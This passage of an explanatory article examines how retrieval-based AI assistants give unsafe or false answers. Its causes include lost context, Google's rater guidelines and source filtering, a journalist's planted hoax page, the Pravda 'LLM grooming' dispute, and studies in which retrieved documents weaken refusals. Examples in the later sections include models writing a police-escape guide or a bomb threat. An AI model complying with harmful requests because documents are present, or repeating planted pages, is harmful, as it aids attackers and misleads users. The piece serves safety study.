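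Google attaches disclaimers to some health summaries, but the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that they appear only after the user clicks "Show more", at the end and in a smaller, lighter font. Even with a large disclaimer at the top, the woman with a result of 35 wouldn't know that she was looking at the range for men.

### Putting the surrounding text back

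Anyone who has both the answer and the page can test for lost context by restoring the surrounding text and checking whether the recommended action changes. The answer drawn from the penny article says to touch a penny to the prongs, but the full article warns against doing so. Similarly, the missing heading of the seizure list shows that its items are things to avoid.

Every excerpt leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless, so the question is whether a reader should still take the action after seeing what was omitted. Alexa could have safely skipped the sentence about internet fame if it had read out the warning. For answers that give no advice, such as the one about mpox, the question is whether the reader should still believe the statement.

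If the recommended action is the same and still dangerous once the context is restored, the missing context is not the problem. A page that sincerely recommends salting a lawn is just as harmful when quoted in full.

The test also works on text that a retrieval system has cut into chunks. Suppose a gardening page has the heading "Never put these on your lawn", followed by "Rock salt, bleach and diesel. They all kill weeds within days." The system cuts the page directly after the heading. A user asks what kills weeds quickly, and the second chunk ranks high because it answers the question almost word for word. Because of the cut, the model receives this chunk without the heading and writes that rock salt, bleach and diesel kill weeds within days. The retrieved text supports everything in the answer, but restoring the heading changes the advice from using these substances to keeping them off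 the lawn.

Overlapping chunks would help in this example because the second chunk would begin with a copy of the heading. They would help less with a list of 50 substances spread over three chunks, because the third chunk would begin with a few items copied from the second and still lack the heading. Engineers could attach the heading to every chunk, but that wouldn't help with a passage like the one about the penny, where the warning comes at the end.

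### Rewriting passages to stand alone

Researchers have also tried to repair passages before anyone uses them elsewhere. Confusingly, they use the word "decontextualization" for the repair rather than for the loss. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define it for a sentence s that appears in a context c. A rewritten sentence s′ is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret s′ without any context.
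2. The truth-conditional meaning of s′ on its own is the same as that of s in c.

A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what would have to be the case for it to be true. A Wikipedia article about Croatia's football team calls reaching the 2018 final "their best result thus far". A version rewritten to stand alone replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

The definition deliberately leaves out what a sentence implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it hasn't, but a valid rewrite doesn't have to preserve that implication.

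Choi and colleagues had people rewrite thousands of Wikipedia sentences to stand alone. In the training set, 60% needed editing, 31% could already stand alone, and the annotators judged that 9% couldn't be repaired with small edits. Two of the researchers then compared 100 rewrites by their best model with human ones. They rated 67.5% of the model's versions as sufficiently and correctly rewritten, against 78.5% of the human versions. The model labeled 5% of sentences as impossible to rewrite, while people labeled 12% that way.

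These are respectable results for Wikipedia, but the method wouldn't have helped with the penny challenge. A valid rewrite would change "The challenge is simple" to "The penny challenge is simple" and leave the instructions unchanged. The definition counts only the preceding sentences as context, and the warning came afterwards. Even if the context included the warning, "do NOT attempt this" isn't part of what the first sentence means, so the definition wouldn't require the rewrite to mention it.

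The rocks answer also falls outside the method because Choi and colleagues assume that the time, place and author of a sentence carry over to its new setting, and a joke loses all three. They were aware of this difficulty and chose Wikipedia partly because social media posts depend on "complex and highly specific social contexts". They also found medical articles harder than popular ones.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) later examined how much context a rewrite should add, using the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If an answer about her wrongly states that she won an athletics medal in 1986, a checker given only "Ann Jansson won a medal" may accept the claim based on a document about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the confusion. Also adding her date of birth and club would make the claim hard to confirm, since few documents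 contain all these details.

They therefore propose that a rewritten claim should be clear on its own (decontextuality) and contain as little extra information as possible (minimality). If E(m) is the set of documents that fully support a rewritten claim m, the best of the clear rewrites is the one with the largest E(m).

To measure the harm from adding too much context, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT answers with two existing methods. They generated articles that supported the original claim but not one of the added details. An automatic checker accepted the original and rejected the rewrite for 3.94% of claims with the more cautious method and 13.42% with the freer one. The researchers read these cases and judged that 43.8% and 72.5% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary information. Averaged across the two methods, about 6% of claims had this problem, enough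 to affect many answers that contain a dozen or more claims.

Minimality is a sensible goal for fact-checking, but it could do harm when applied to dangerous advice. More documents support a description of the penny challenge alone than support the description together with a warning, so minimality would favour the version without the warning.

Newer methods differ in what they keep. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) breaks a sentence into clause-like units, finds the ambiguous ones, and adds related information from elsewhere in the text. It treats attribution as one of the relations that may not make a sentence clearer. In Full Fact's cases, a few words of attribution, such as "a false post claims that", would have shown that the claims were false.

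*From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts reusable evidence from fact-checking articles and labels attributions and qualifications separately as "context". This preserves them, but a system that later retrieves only the main statement could still omit them.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the model to stop and answer "Cannot be decontextualized". This is useful because some sentences shouldn't be repeated outside their original page at all, but the model has to recognise them. The check in *TriQua* (2026) shows why that is difficult. A language model first reads only the extracted fact, as a naive reader would, and looks for words such as "she" or "this" that refer to something outside it. If "Don't hold down a person who is having a seizure" loses its "don't", the remaining sentence contains no such word to show that anything is missing.

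### How much context is enough

A simple rule, such as always including two sentences on either side, would have been enough for the penny article, but it would fail for the fortieth item on a list of forbidden weedkillers because the heading is much further away. Even on Wikipedia, annotators in an early trial by Choi and colleagues needed the full document for 10% to 20% of examples.

Including the whole page every time isn't a good solution either. When Choi and colleagues asked people to compare answers to 150 questions, participants chose a single rewritten sentence over the full paragraph 850 times to 456, with 234 undecided. They were judging answers to factual questions on a small screen, so their preference is weak evidence about safety, but it gives companies a reason to keep answers short.

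Sometimes the page doesn't contain the missing context. Even the whole 2018 article about Telegram that Alexa used couldn't have included what Apple did later. A page that lists every normal range for a liver test doesn't show which one applies to the person asking, so an assistant would have to give all the ranges with their conditions or first ask the user's age and sex.

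## Choosing sources: what search quality ratings measure and miss

Restoring the context doesn't help when the page itself is bad, so companies also use source filtering to keep such pages out of the retrieved text. This requires judging which pages are good, and the most detailed public attempt to explain how is the manual Google writes for the people who rate its search results.

### What the raters do

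About 16,000 people, all employed by outside firms, rate search results for Google. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, puts about 7,000 of them in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America. Google expects them to study its rating manual and take a test on it before they begin. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. Google had not issued a 2026 edition by 2 October 2026, when Rijo's article appeared.

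A rater receives a query, a language, a location and the results, then gives two separate ratings. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its own purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. For someone searching for how to remove weeds from a lawn, an excellent guide to pruning roses has high Page Quality but fails on Needs Met. The similarity scores in retrieval systems roughly approximate Needs Met but don't measure Page Quality.

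No single rating moves a page up or down in Google's results. Google couldn't rank pages that way, because nobody could rate every page on the web. Google (2023) says the ratings "don't directly influence ranking".

The ratings influence search rankings indirectly. When engineers propose a change to the ranking, raters compare the results with and without it. Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023. According to Rijo, court records show that the ratings also supply some of the data the ranking systems learn from.

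Google also combines the ratings across a sample of queries into a score from 0 to 100, which it calls information satisfaction. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a US court in October 2023 that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

A score like this is useful for measuring everyday quality, but it barely reflects rare harm. Suppose the score is a simple average over a sample of 10,000 queries. If one query falls from 80 to 0 because its top result now advises holding down someone having a seizure, the average drops by 0.008 points, about a sixtieth of what Nayak thought Wikipedia contributed to the score.

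### How a page earns its rating

Google gives raters three steps for Page Quality:

1. Work out the true purpose of the page. If it is harmful or deceptive, the rating is Lowest.
2. Assess whether the page could cause harm. If it is harmful, untrustworthy or spammy, the rating is Lowest.
3. Otherwise, rate how well the page achieves its purpose.

A polished page that sells a fake cancer cure stops at step 2, the check for harm. Harm includes encouraging people to injure themselves or others, inciting hatred against a group, and misleading people in ways that could hurt them, such as claiming that lemons cure cancer. A page fails this check if there is a reasonable possibility that it would harm its most vulnerable visitors.

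These grounds clearly cover dangerous advice and easy-to-copy instructions for violence, but they fit some other harms less well. A forum remark that someone is too stupid to own a house would probably not justify a Lowest rating, since Google warns raters that much off-putting content doesn't qualify. A false accusation of theft against a local gardener might count as a harmful unsubstantiated claim, but the rater would first have to find out that it was false. Google asks raters to do research only as far as "the task time allows".

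Standards are highest for topics that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL, which could significantly affect people's health, safety or finances, or the welfare of society. To identify them, Google suggests asking whether a careful person would consult an expert to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. In the manual's table of examples, tsunami evacuation routes are clearly YMYL, how often to replace a toothbrush may be, and how often to wash jeans is not. Among internet challenges, a post about eating laundry detergent pods is clearly YMYL, while a hot sauce challenge is borderline.

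In step 3, raters consider the effort, originality, skill and accuracy that went into the page, and something Google abbreviates as E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review.
- Expertise is the necessary knowledge or skill. Google's example is that a skilled electrician is a better source on rewiring a house than someone who merely loves old houses.
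- Authoritativeness means being a go-to source, as a government's passport office is for passport renewals.
- Trust is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters most. As Google points out, a scammer may have great experience and expertise in running scams, but the page is still untrustworthy.

In July 2022 Google added a clarification to its guidelines for search quality raters that low quality and harmful pages "can occur on any type of website", according to the change log in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th*. Under the current edition, raters must check pages for harm even on the sites of governments, universities and charities, and must give a harmfully misleading page the Lowest rating whoever published it. An assistant that trusts everything on a reputable domain is therefore less careful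 than Google asks its raters to be.

The September 2025 revision added examples of how to rate AI Overviews. Google called it a minor update that did not change its rating guidance, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025). The new examples seem to mirror those for featured snippets and knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person, place or thing), according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). The similarity is convenient for raters, but an AI Overview can mix several pages, unlike a featured snippet, which copies one.

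### From the page to the sentence

A well-known children's hospital might publish an article on its website called "Using paracetamol safely when your child has a fever", written by a hospital pharmacist. The pharmacist explains how much to give and how long to wait between doses, and halfway down warns, "Many parents give another dose after an hour if the fever hasn't come down. This can damage a child's liver."

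A rater might assess it like this:

1. **Purpose.** The page exists to help parents, and nothing about it is deceptive.
2. **Harm.** It describes a dangerous habit, but it also explains the risk. Google exempts pages that portray a dangerous activity in a way that discourages others from trying it, so the page passes.
3. **Topic.** Medicine for children is clearly YMYL, so the remaining standards are strict.
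4. **Content.** The advice is accurate and agrees with expert consensus, and the title describes it well.
5. **Reputation and trust.** Independent medical sources recommend the hospital, and the author has the right expertise.

The page gets a rating of High or Highest. It would also score well on Needs Met for a parent who searches for "child still hot an hour after paracetamol".

That parent asks an assistant instead, and it replies, "Many parents give another dose after an hour if the fever hasn't come down." A web page that offered only this sentence as advice would fail at step 2, because health advice that contradicts expert consensus and could cause serious harm is grounds for a Lowest rating. The hospital's page contains the same sentence but is exempt because it also includes the sentence about the liver, which the assistant leaves out.

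The penny challenge is a real example of the same problem. The full article warned readers against the challenge, so a rater would have had little reason to choose Lowest, and a filter based on Page Quality would have let the page through to Alexa. Google's exemptions for news, education, fiction and satire are right for pages that people read whole. But under those exemptions, a page can get a high rating even if it is full of sentences that nobody should repeat out of context, such as satire that an assistant repeats as fact.

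Forum threads are a harder case because they have many authors. Google counts a sincere discussion among people coping with liver cancer treatment as valuable experience, but it wants information about treatment options and life expectancy to come from experts. Somebody in such a thread will eventually mention how long their doctors expect them to live. A rater can value the discussion without relying on that figure, but a retriever given the query "liver cancer life expectancy" will pick out the post that contains it.

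Needs Met ratings come closer to measuring what the user receives. Raters judge result blocks, the separate items on a results page, and the manual distinguishes between a block's own content and the page it links to. A rater who saw the sentence about the extra dose in a snippet could mark it down even though the hospital's page is excellent. But raters only see a sample of queries, and their ratings help improve the system later rather than stop the answer a parent is reading now.

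### Ways to filter, and what they cost

An **allow list** names the only sites that an assistant may use. A hospital could restrict its chatbot to its own pages and those of a few national health services. This is the strictest kind of source filtering, because it excludes a new scam site even if nobody has noticed it yet. But if none of the listed sites discusses a rare side effect, the assistant cannot retrieve anything about it, even if a university page explains it well.

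Allow lists also need maintenance, because the content at a listed address can change. Google describes a practice called expired domain abuse, in which someone buys the lapsed web address of a government agency, charity or school and uses its reputation to attract visitors to new content. Hackers can also alter pages on a site that its legitimate owner still runs.

A **block list** excludes known bad sites. It removes very few good answers because the rest of the web remains available. But someone has to find each bad site first, and its owner can move the same text to a new address in an afternoon.

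Reliability scores give each source a number instead of a yes-or-no decision, and the operator sets a minimum. The operator can require a higher score for medicine than for film trivia, much as Google's raters apply stricter standards to "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics. But a single score for a whole site doesn't show how its reliability varies by topic. Google asks raters to judge reputation by topic because a site can be an excellent source of funny videos and a terrible source of financial advice.

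Sites with no score are hard to handle. Google tells raters that many small websites have little or no reputation information, and that this is "not indicative of high or low quality". A rater can then examine the page itself more closely, but a filter that relies only on the score must either admit or exclude the site. If 980 of 1,000 unscored sites are honest and 20 are deceptive, excluding them all blocks 49 honest sites for each deceptive one, while admitting them all lets in all 20 deceptive sites.

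Some honest sites are more likely to lose out than others. Raters look for reputation in news articles, Wikipedia, expert recommendations and reviews, and large organisations in rich countries have more of these than a patients' group with 200 members or a local paper in a minority language. The patients' group may know more than any hospital about living with the disease. A filter that treats fame as reliability would exclude it, and the people who most need its advice would get a general page instead.

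**Passage screening** examines the retrieved chunk, whatever site it came from. It could have stopped "Kill your foster parents", and it might catch the sentence about the extra dose. But it makes the opposite mistake from a page rating, rejecting acceptable text because it lacks the page's context. Google's examples of pages that are not harmful include the dictionary definition of a slur and a historical documentary with speeches by Nazi leaders. A screener that receives only one paragraph of such a speech could reasonably reject it, and a student asking what the Nazis told voters would then get a less complete answer.

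An operator can combine these methods, for instance with an allow list for medical questions and a block list with passage screening for everything else. The operator then has to classify each question correctly. "How long do people keep lilies indoors?" sounds like a question about flowers, but it is also a medical question if the user has a cat, because lilies are poisonous to cats.

People will also disagree about who should judge sources. Expert consensus settles whether lemons cure cancer, but it is less help in comparing healthcare systems, a subject Google itself lists as reasonably debatable. Google tells raters to set aside their own religious and political views and represent the cultural standards of their area. That is a sensible rule for search results, but it leaves local minorities with standards that aren't their own. Website owners also have money at stake, since an assistant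 sends no visitors to a site it never retrieves. An operator that publishes its criteria makes these disputes easier to settle, but also shows manipulators what to imitate.

### Topics with few good pages

Filtering works best on subjects that many people have written about. If 50 of 1,000 pages about flu are bad, a perfect filter leaves 950, so the assistant still has almost as many to draw on.

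Suppose only six web pages cover a rare condition, and four of them are bad. A simple system that always puts the best five pages into the prompt must include at least three bad ones, however good its ranking is. A perfect filter would leave two pages. A filter that sometimes removes good pages by mistake may leave one or none, and the assistant then has to answer from what the model learned in training or say that it found nothing reliable.

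The question about eating rocks had this problem because a joke was one of very few pages on the subject. Such gaps can also exist without satire, when an event happened an hour ago, a product is new, or the question names someone who isn't famous. Reliable publishers often have good reasons not to cover a subject. A medical journal, for example, doesn't publish an article about every made-up disease.

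The operator can require each passage to meet a minimum standard instead of always supplying five. The assistant would then say "I couldn't find a good source for that" more often, which may irritate users, and a competitor's assistant may not give such answers. It would still have been the better answer to the question about rocks.

### A page planted in 20 minutes

When the web has little on a topic, that also gives an opportunity to anyone who wants an assistant to repeat something. In February 2026 the BBC published a test by its technology journalist Thomas Germain, who had written a false article on his own website. The article ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with Germain in first place. As evidence he cited the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. Some of his rivals were invented, and others were real colleagues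 who had agreed to take part, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

The article took about 20 minutes to write. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) gives the same times as Newser.

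One journalist's experiment with one page can't establish how often such tricks succeed. The trick was also easier because Germain invented a topic, ranking technology journalists by hot dogs eaten, that no other page was likely to cover. A false claim about a common medicine would have had to compete with thousands of better pages. Lies about a small business or a private person face much less competition and could do serious harm.

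An allow list would have stopped the page, unless it included Germain's site. A block list would not have, because the site presumably had no earlier violations. A reliability score might have helped the hoax, since Germain is a BBC journalist. Passage screening would have missed the page because it looks for harmful text, and the page was about eating hot dogs. A human rater who searched for the championship and found no trace of it could have given the page a Lowest rating for deception, but the claim appeared in chatbots' answers within a day, and raters never visit most pages.

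Google responded to this kind of manipulation in May 2026 by changing its spam policies, which now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Sites that break the rules can rank lower in the results or disappear from them. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, which would mean those rules were in force when Germain's page got through.

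Drawing on research at Cornell Tech, Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that enforcement at the source is difficult. A rule against manipulation depends on intent, and a page that praises its own author may be a hoax, an advertisement or true.

There are signs of progress with one common form, in which companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first, as Germain did with hot dogs. The search consultant Lily Ray found that AI Overviews had reduced their citations of such lists by 38%, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% did not mention the company that had ranked itself first. An answer can therefore draw on a self-serving page without repeating its self-promotion, although the other 17%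 did name the company.

### The Pravda dispute

Governments can use the same technique. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites have few human readers, and one theory is that they exist mainly to get Russian propaganda into search results and the training data of language models. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, an American company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested the idea in an audit it published in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, rejected it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. In 56 answers, or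 about one in eight, they linked to articles from the network.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a note that the source was disputed or unverified. The references tended to appear when the question was so narrow that reputable outlets had published little about it. The researchers attributed such answers mainly to this lack of better sources and found little evidence that the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models.

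The two tests measured different things, so their rates of 33% and 5% don't contradict each other. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and a third of its prompts imitated a propagandist. Those prompts are harmful requests, whereas the neutral ones resemble what an ordinary reader might ask. A combined rate of 33% could mean that chatbots mislead a third of all users, or that they help nearly every propagandist and mislead hardly anyone else. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies need site ratings. This doesn't justify dismissing its results, but it makes the smaller academic test a valuable check.

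The two explanations are also compatible. Flooding the web with articles should work best on subjects nobody else has written about, and Germain's page succeeded on such a subject. The explanation based on a lack of better sources shows why flooding may achieve little on a subject that reputable newspapers cover every day.

If the volume of propaganda is the main cause, an operator that blocks the network's 150 sites should solve most of the problem until new ones appear. But if the cause is a lack of good pages, the search will return the next-best match, perhaps a blog that copied the story from Pravda last week. An assistant that must always answer will then repeat the claim with a more respectable link. NewsGuard's audit counted non-answers separately from rejections, and a non-answer may be the most accurate reply when no reliable outlet has examined a claim.

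## Why safe sources can still lead to unsafe answers

An assistant can give unsafe answers even when its operator has filtered out every harmful page and its model refuses dangerous requests on its own. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether such models would keep refusing when given documents that contained nothing dangerous to repeat, and many did not.

The studies cover only harmful requests, such as requests for help with violence, fraud or malware. They help establish how much of a harmful answer comes from the sources and how much from the model, which matters when deciding who is responsible for it.

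### The same questions with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues put each of their 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models under three conditions. In the first, the model answered without retrieval, using only its own knowledge. In the second, it received the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question and was told to use only those. In the third, it received the same paragraphs but could also use its own knowledge. Another model, Llama Guard 2, then classified every answer as safe or unsafe.

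Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when they had documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

Wikipedia describes famous malware and weapons in some detail, so An and colleagues checked whether the unsafe answers could have come from the retrieved paragraphs. They had two models look for harmful answers in the paragraphs, and reviewed by hand the ones that both models flagged. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if even one contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most of those were about malware.

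### What a perfect filter would remove

When all five paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. When at least one paragraph was unsafe, the figure was 31.5%. Weighting each rate by how often it applied gives the overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

Unsafe documents make an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but they are rare, so they account for less than a fifth of unsafe answers.

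Suppose a system is asked 10,000 harmful questions. About 9,470 would retrieve only safe paragraphs and produce 748 unsafe answers, and the other 530 would produce 167, for a total of 915. If a perfect filter replaced every unsafe paragraph with a safe one, all 10,000 questions would have a 7.9% chance of an unsafe answer, so 790 unsafe answers would remain. The filter would prevent 125, or about 14%. Switching retrieval off would leave about 30.

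The calculation assumes that the 530 questions would give similar results to the others if they had safe paragraphs. This may not be quite right, because so many of them are about malware, but there are too few of them to change the result much.

The same calculation for some of the other models shows how much the result varies. The last column is calculated from the published rates, and the "safe documents" column also gives the rate that would remain after perfect filtering.

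| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | Overall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B were equally safe without documents, so a safety test without retrieval wouldn't have revealed any difference between them. With the same safe paragraphs in the prompt, Llama-3-8B was about eleven times as likely as Claude to give an unsafe answer. An operator using Llama-3-8B could have reduced unsafe answers from 9.2% to 1.0% by changing the model, but only to 7.9% by perfecting its sources.

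Gemma-7B gave fewer unsafe answers with safe documents than without any, but An and colleagues found that this was misleading, partly because the model was bad at reading the documents. When they gave the models harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant.

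### Where the unsafe material comes from

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when they were provided with safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. Other times it added material from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to help someone escape from the police by car when it had no documents. It wrote a guide when its prompt included retrieved paragraphs about the history of car chases, the legal debate about them, an American fugitive and the tactics of Spitfire pilots. Only one tip came from these paragraphs, which mentioned that police sometimes attach GPS trackers to cars instead of chasing them. The guide recommended such trackers to the fleeing driver, which makes no sense. Most of the rest came from the model's training.

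The guide also advised the driver to consider surrendering. It counted as unsafe even though it wouldn't have helped a criminal much, so a rate of 9.2% doesn't mean that 9.2% of would-be criminals got useful help.

An and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in safety training, when a model learns to refuse. Developers mostly train refusals on questions presented alone. When the same question comes with five paragraphs and an instruction to use them, it looks like a summarising task, and the learned refusal may not carry over. Once the model has begun to answer, it uses whatever it has learned to make the answer helpful. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the findings that even a single document changed the models' behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

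Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of harmless questions correctly when given five irrelevant paragraphs, compared with 65.2% when given relevant ones. This suggests that it normally keeps closely to its documents, but it filled the car chase guide with tips that weren't in the documents it received.

### Documents with and without the answer

An and colleagues used a real search method, so they couldn't control which paragraphs each question retrieved. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed this uncertainty by choosing the documents themselves. They tested five open models, whose files anyone can download, on 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

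- no documents
- a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the harmful answer
- articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer
- articles on unrelated subjects, such as birds or gardening

The study measured accuracy and harmfulness, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of answers that conveyed the specific dangerous information the question asked for. Harmfulness is the share that at least two of three automated judges flagged as unsafe. An accurate answer may not be flagged if, for instance, it describes a historical event, and an inaccurate one can still be harmful if the model supplies some other dangerous detail.

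The accuracy scores were:

| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models became much more likely to give the dangerous information when it was in the text they were given. Harmfulness was lower than accuracy overall, but it was also highest in this condition for every model. This is consistent with An and colleagues' view that unsafe documents are dangerous, and it is a good reason to filter them. Each article was an ordinary Wikipedia page, so an operator can't assume that a reputable encyclopedia is safe for every request.

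The results for articles without the answer are more mixed. Harmfulness fell back to about the level without documents, or below it, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. It stayed slightly higher for Phi, though still very low. Only Qwen remained clearly more harmful than it was without documents.

Qwen's accuracy hardly changed in this condition, from 15.9% to 17.3%, so it was mostly producing harmful material other than the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given articles on the topic, it replied that they didn't contain the details, then listed steps anyway. Given unrelated articles, it gave the same reply but no steps.

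Every model behaved most safely when given unrelated articles, which counts against the idea that long prompts alone weaken safety training. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that many of these refusals aren't about safety. When Phi was asked about a way of killing people with no documents to draw on, it refused on ethical grounds. Given articles about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. A refusal like that gives no reason to expect another when a search returns a relevant article.

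Safe documents caused much more trouble in the 2025 study by An and colleagues than in the one by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. The studies used different models and judges, but the difference in questions may matter more. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading political speech, which a model can do without knowing any particular fact. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for specific information. A model that must use only its documents has an obvious reason to stop when the requested fact is missing, but not when someone wants a speech. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

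### Pages that warn against the act

An article that lacks the answer is neutral, but many web pages argue against a dangerous act. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether such pages make a model more cautious.

The researchers collected 1,405 real web pages on the topics of 320 harmful requests. A model rated each page's stance from 1 (opposed the act, for example with warnings or counterarguments) to 5 (directly provided what was requested). The researchers then gave eight open models a request and the address of a page. Each model fetched the page and answered, and GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

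The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with pages that directly enabled the act. Even with pages that opposed the act, it was 2.25, or 25% higher than with no page. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

The 25% is a rise in the average score, not in the number of unsafe answers. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, so the change of 0.45 points is more informative. If full refusal had counted as 0 instead of 1, the same change would have been from 0.80 to 1.25, a rise of 56%.

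Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen. With the opposing pages, their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Gemma's score fell slightly. The study's results are therefore closer to those of *RAG-Safety-Bench* than its headline figure suggests, since both found that the effect depends on the model and that Qwen is particularly susceptible.

In one example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no web page to draw on. It was then able to fetch a fire-safety trainer's guide to evacuating a building after a bomb threat, which didn't explain how to write one. With the guide, the model wrote a detailed threat and added a note that sending it would be illegal.

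Nawal and colleagues traced the source of harmful material in two Qwen models. In 54 cases where an opposing page had raised the score, they scored the page as if it were an answer. The pages averaged about 2, while the models' answers averaged more than 4. Roughly 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers didn't occur on the page. The researchers also removed the models' tendency to refuse and gave them the same requests without a page. Where this produced harmful material, most of the original answers shared more words with that material than with the web page.

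The researchers then varied the pages to find out which part mattered. With no page, Qwen2.5-7B put a probability of 0.83 on opening its answer with words typical of a refusal. With the opposing page in its prompt, this dropped to 0.18. It rose back to 0.65 when the researchers replaced the terms about the dangerous topic but kept the warnings, and an unrelated article gave 0.77. Mentioning the topic therefore seems to have been enough to make the model comply, and the warnings were not the cause.

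This is a problem for search because a good search engine returns pages about the topic of the question. When Nawal and colleagues gave all eight models irrelevant pages, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the average with no page. But an assistant that retrieved only irrelevant pages would be useless.

### Separating fetching from answering

The timing of the harmful request also affected the score. In the main experiment, the model received the request and the page's address together, fetched the page and then answered. In another version, the user first asked it only to fetch the page, then made the harmful request in the next message. With the same page and fetching tool, the average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, with decreases in seven of the eight models.

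Nawal and colleagues propose that a model that has already fetched a page to serve a harmful request has begun to carry it out, and is then less likely to refuse. They call this commitment bias. To test a simpler explanation, that an extra message just gives the model another chance to refuse, they put a friendly greeting before the usual combined request. Across six models, the greeting lowered the score by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for separating the two steps, so the extra message may explain about a third of the benefit.

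Separating fetching from answering didn't make the models less useful. Seven models answered 85.0% of harmless trivia questions correctly when they fetched the page first, and 68.5% when they had to fetch and answer together.

Still, separating the steps removed only about a quarter of the increase that retrieval had caused over the no-page average of 1.80. Separation is also easiest when the page is known in advance, as when a user pastes a link or a company's chatbot always uses the same manual. A web search assistant has to read the question before it can decide what to fetch. An operator could have a different program do the searching and paste the results into the prompt, and that arrangement scored 2.47, nearly as low as separation.

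### How far the results carry

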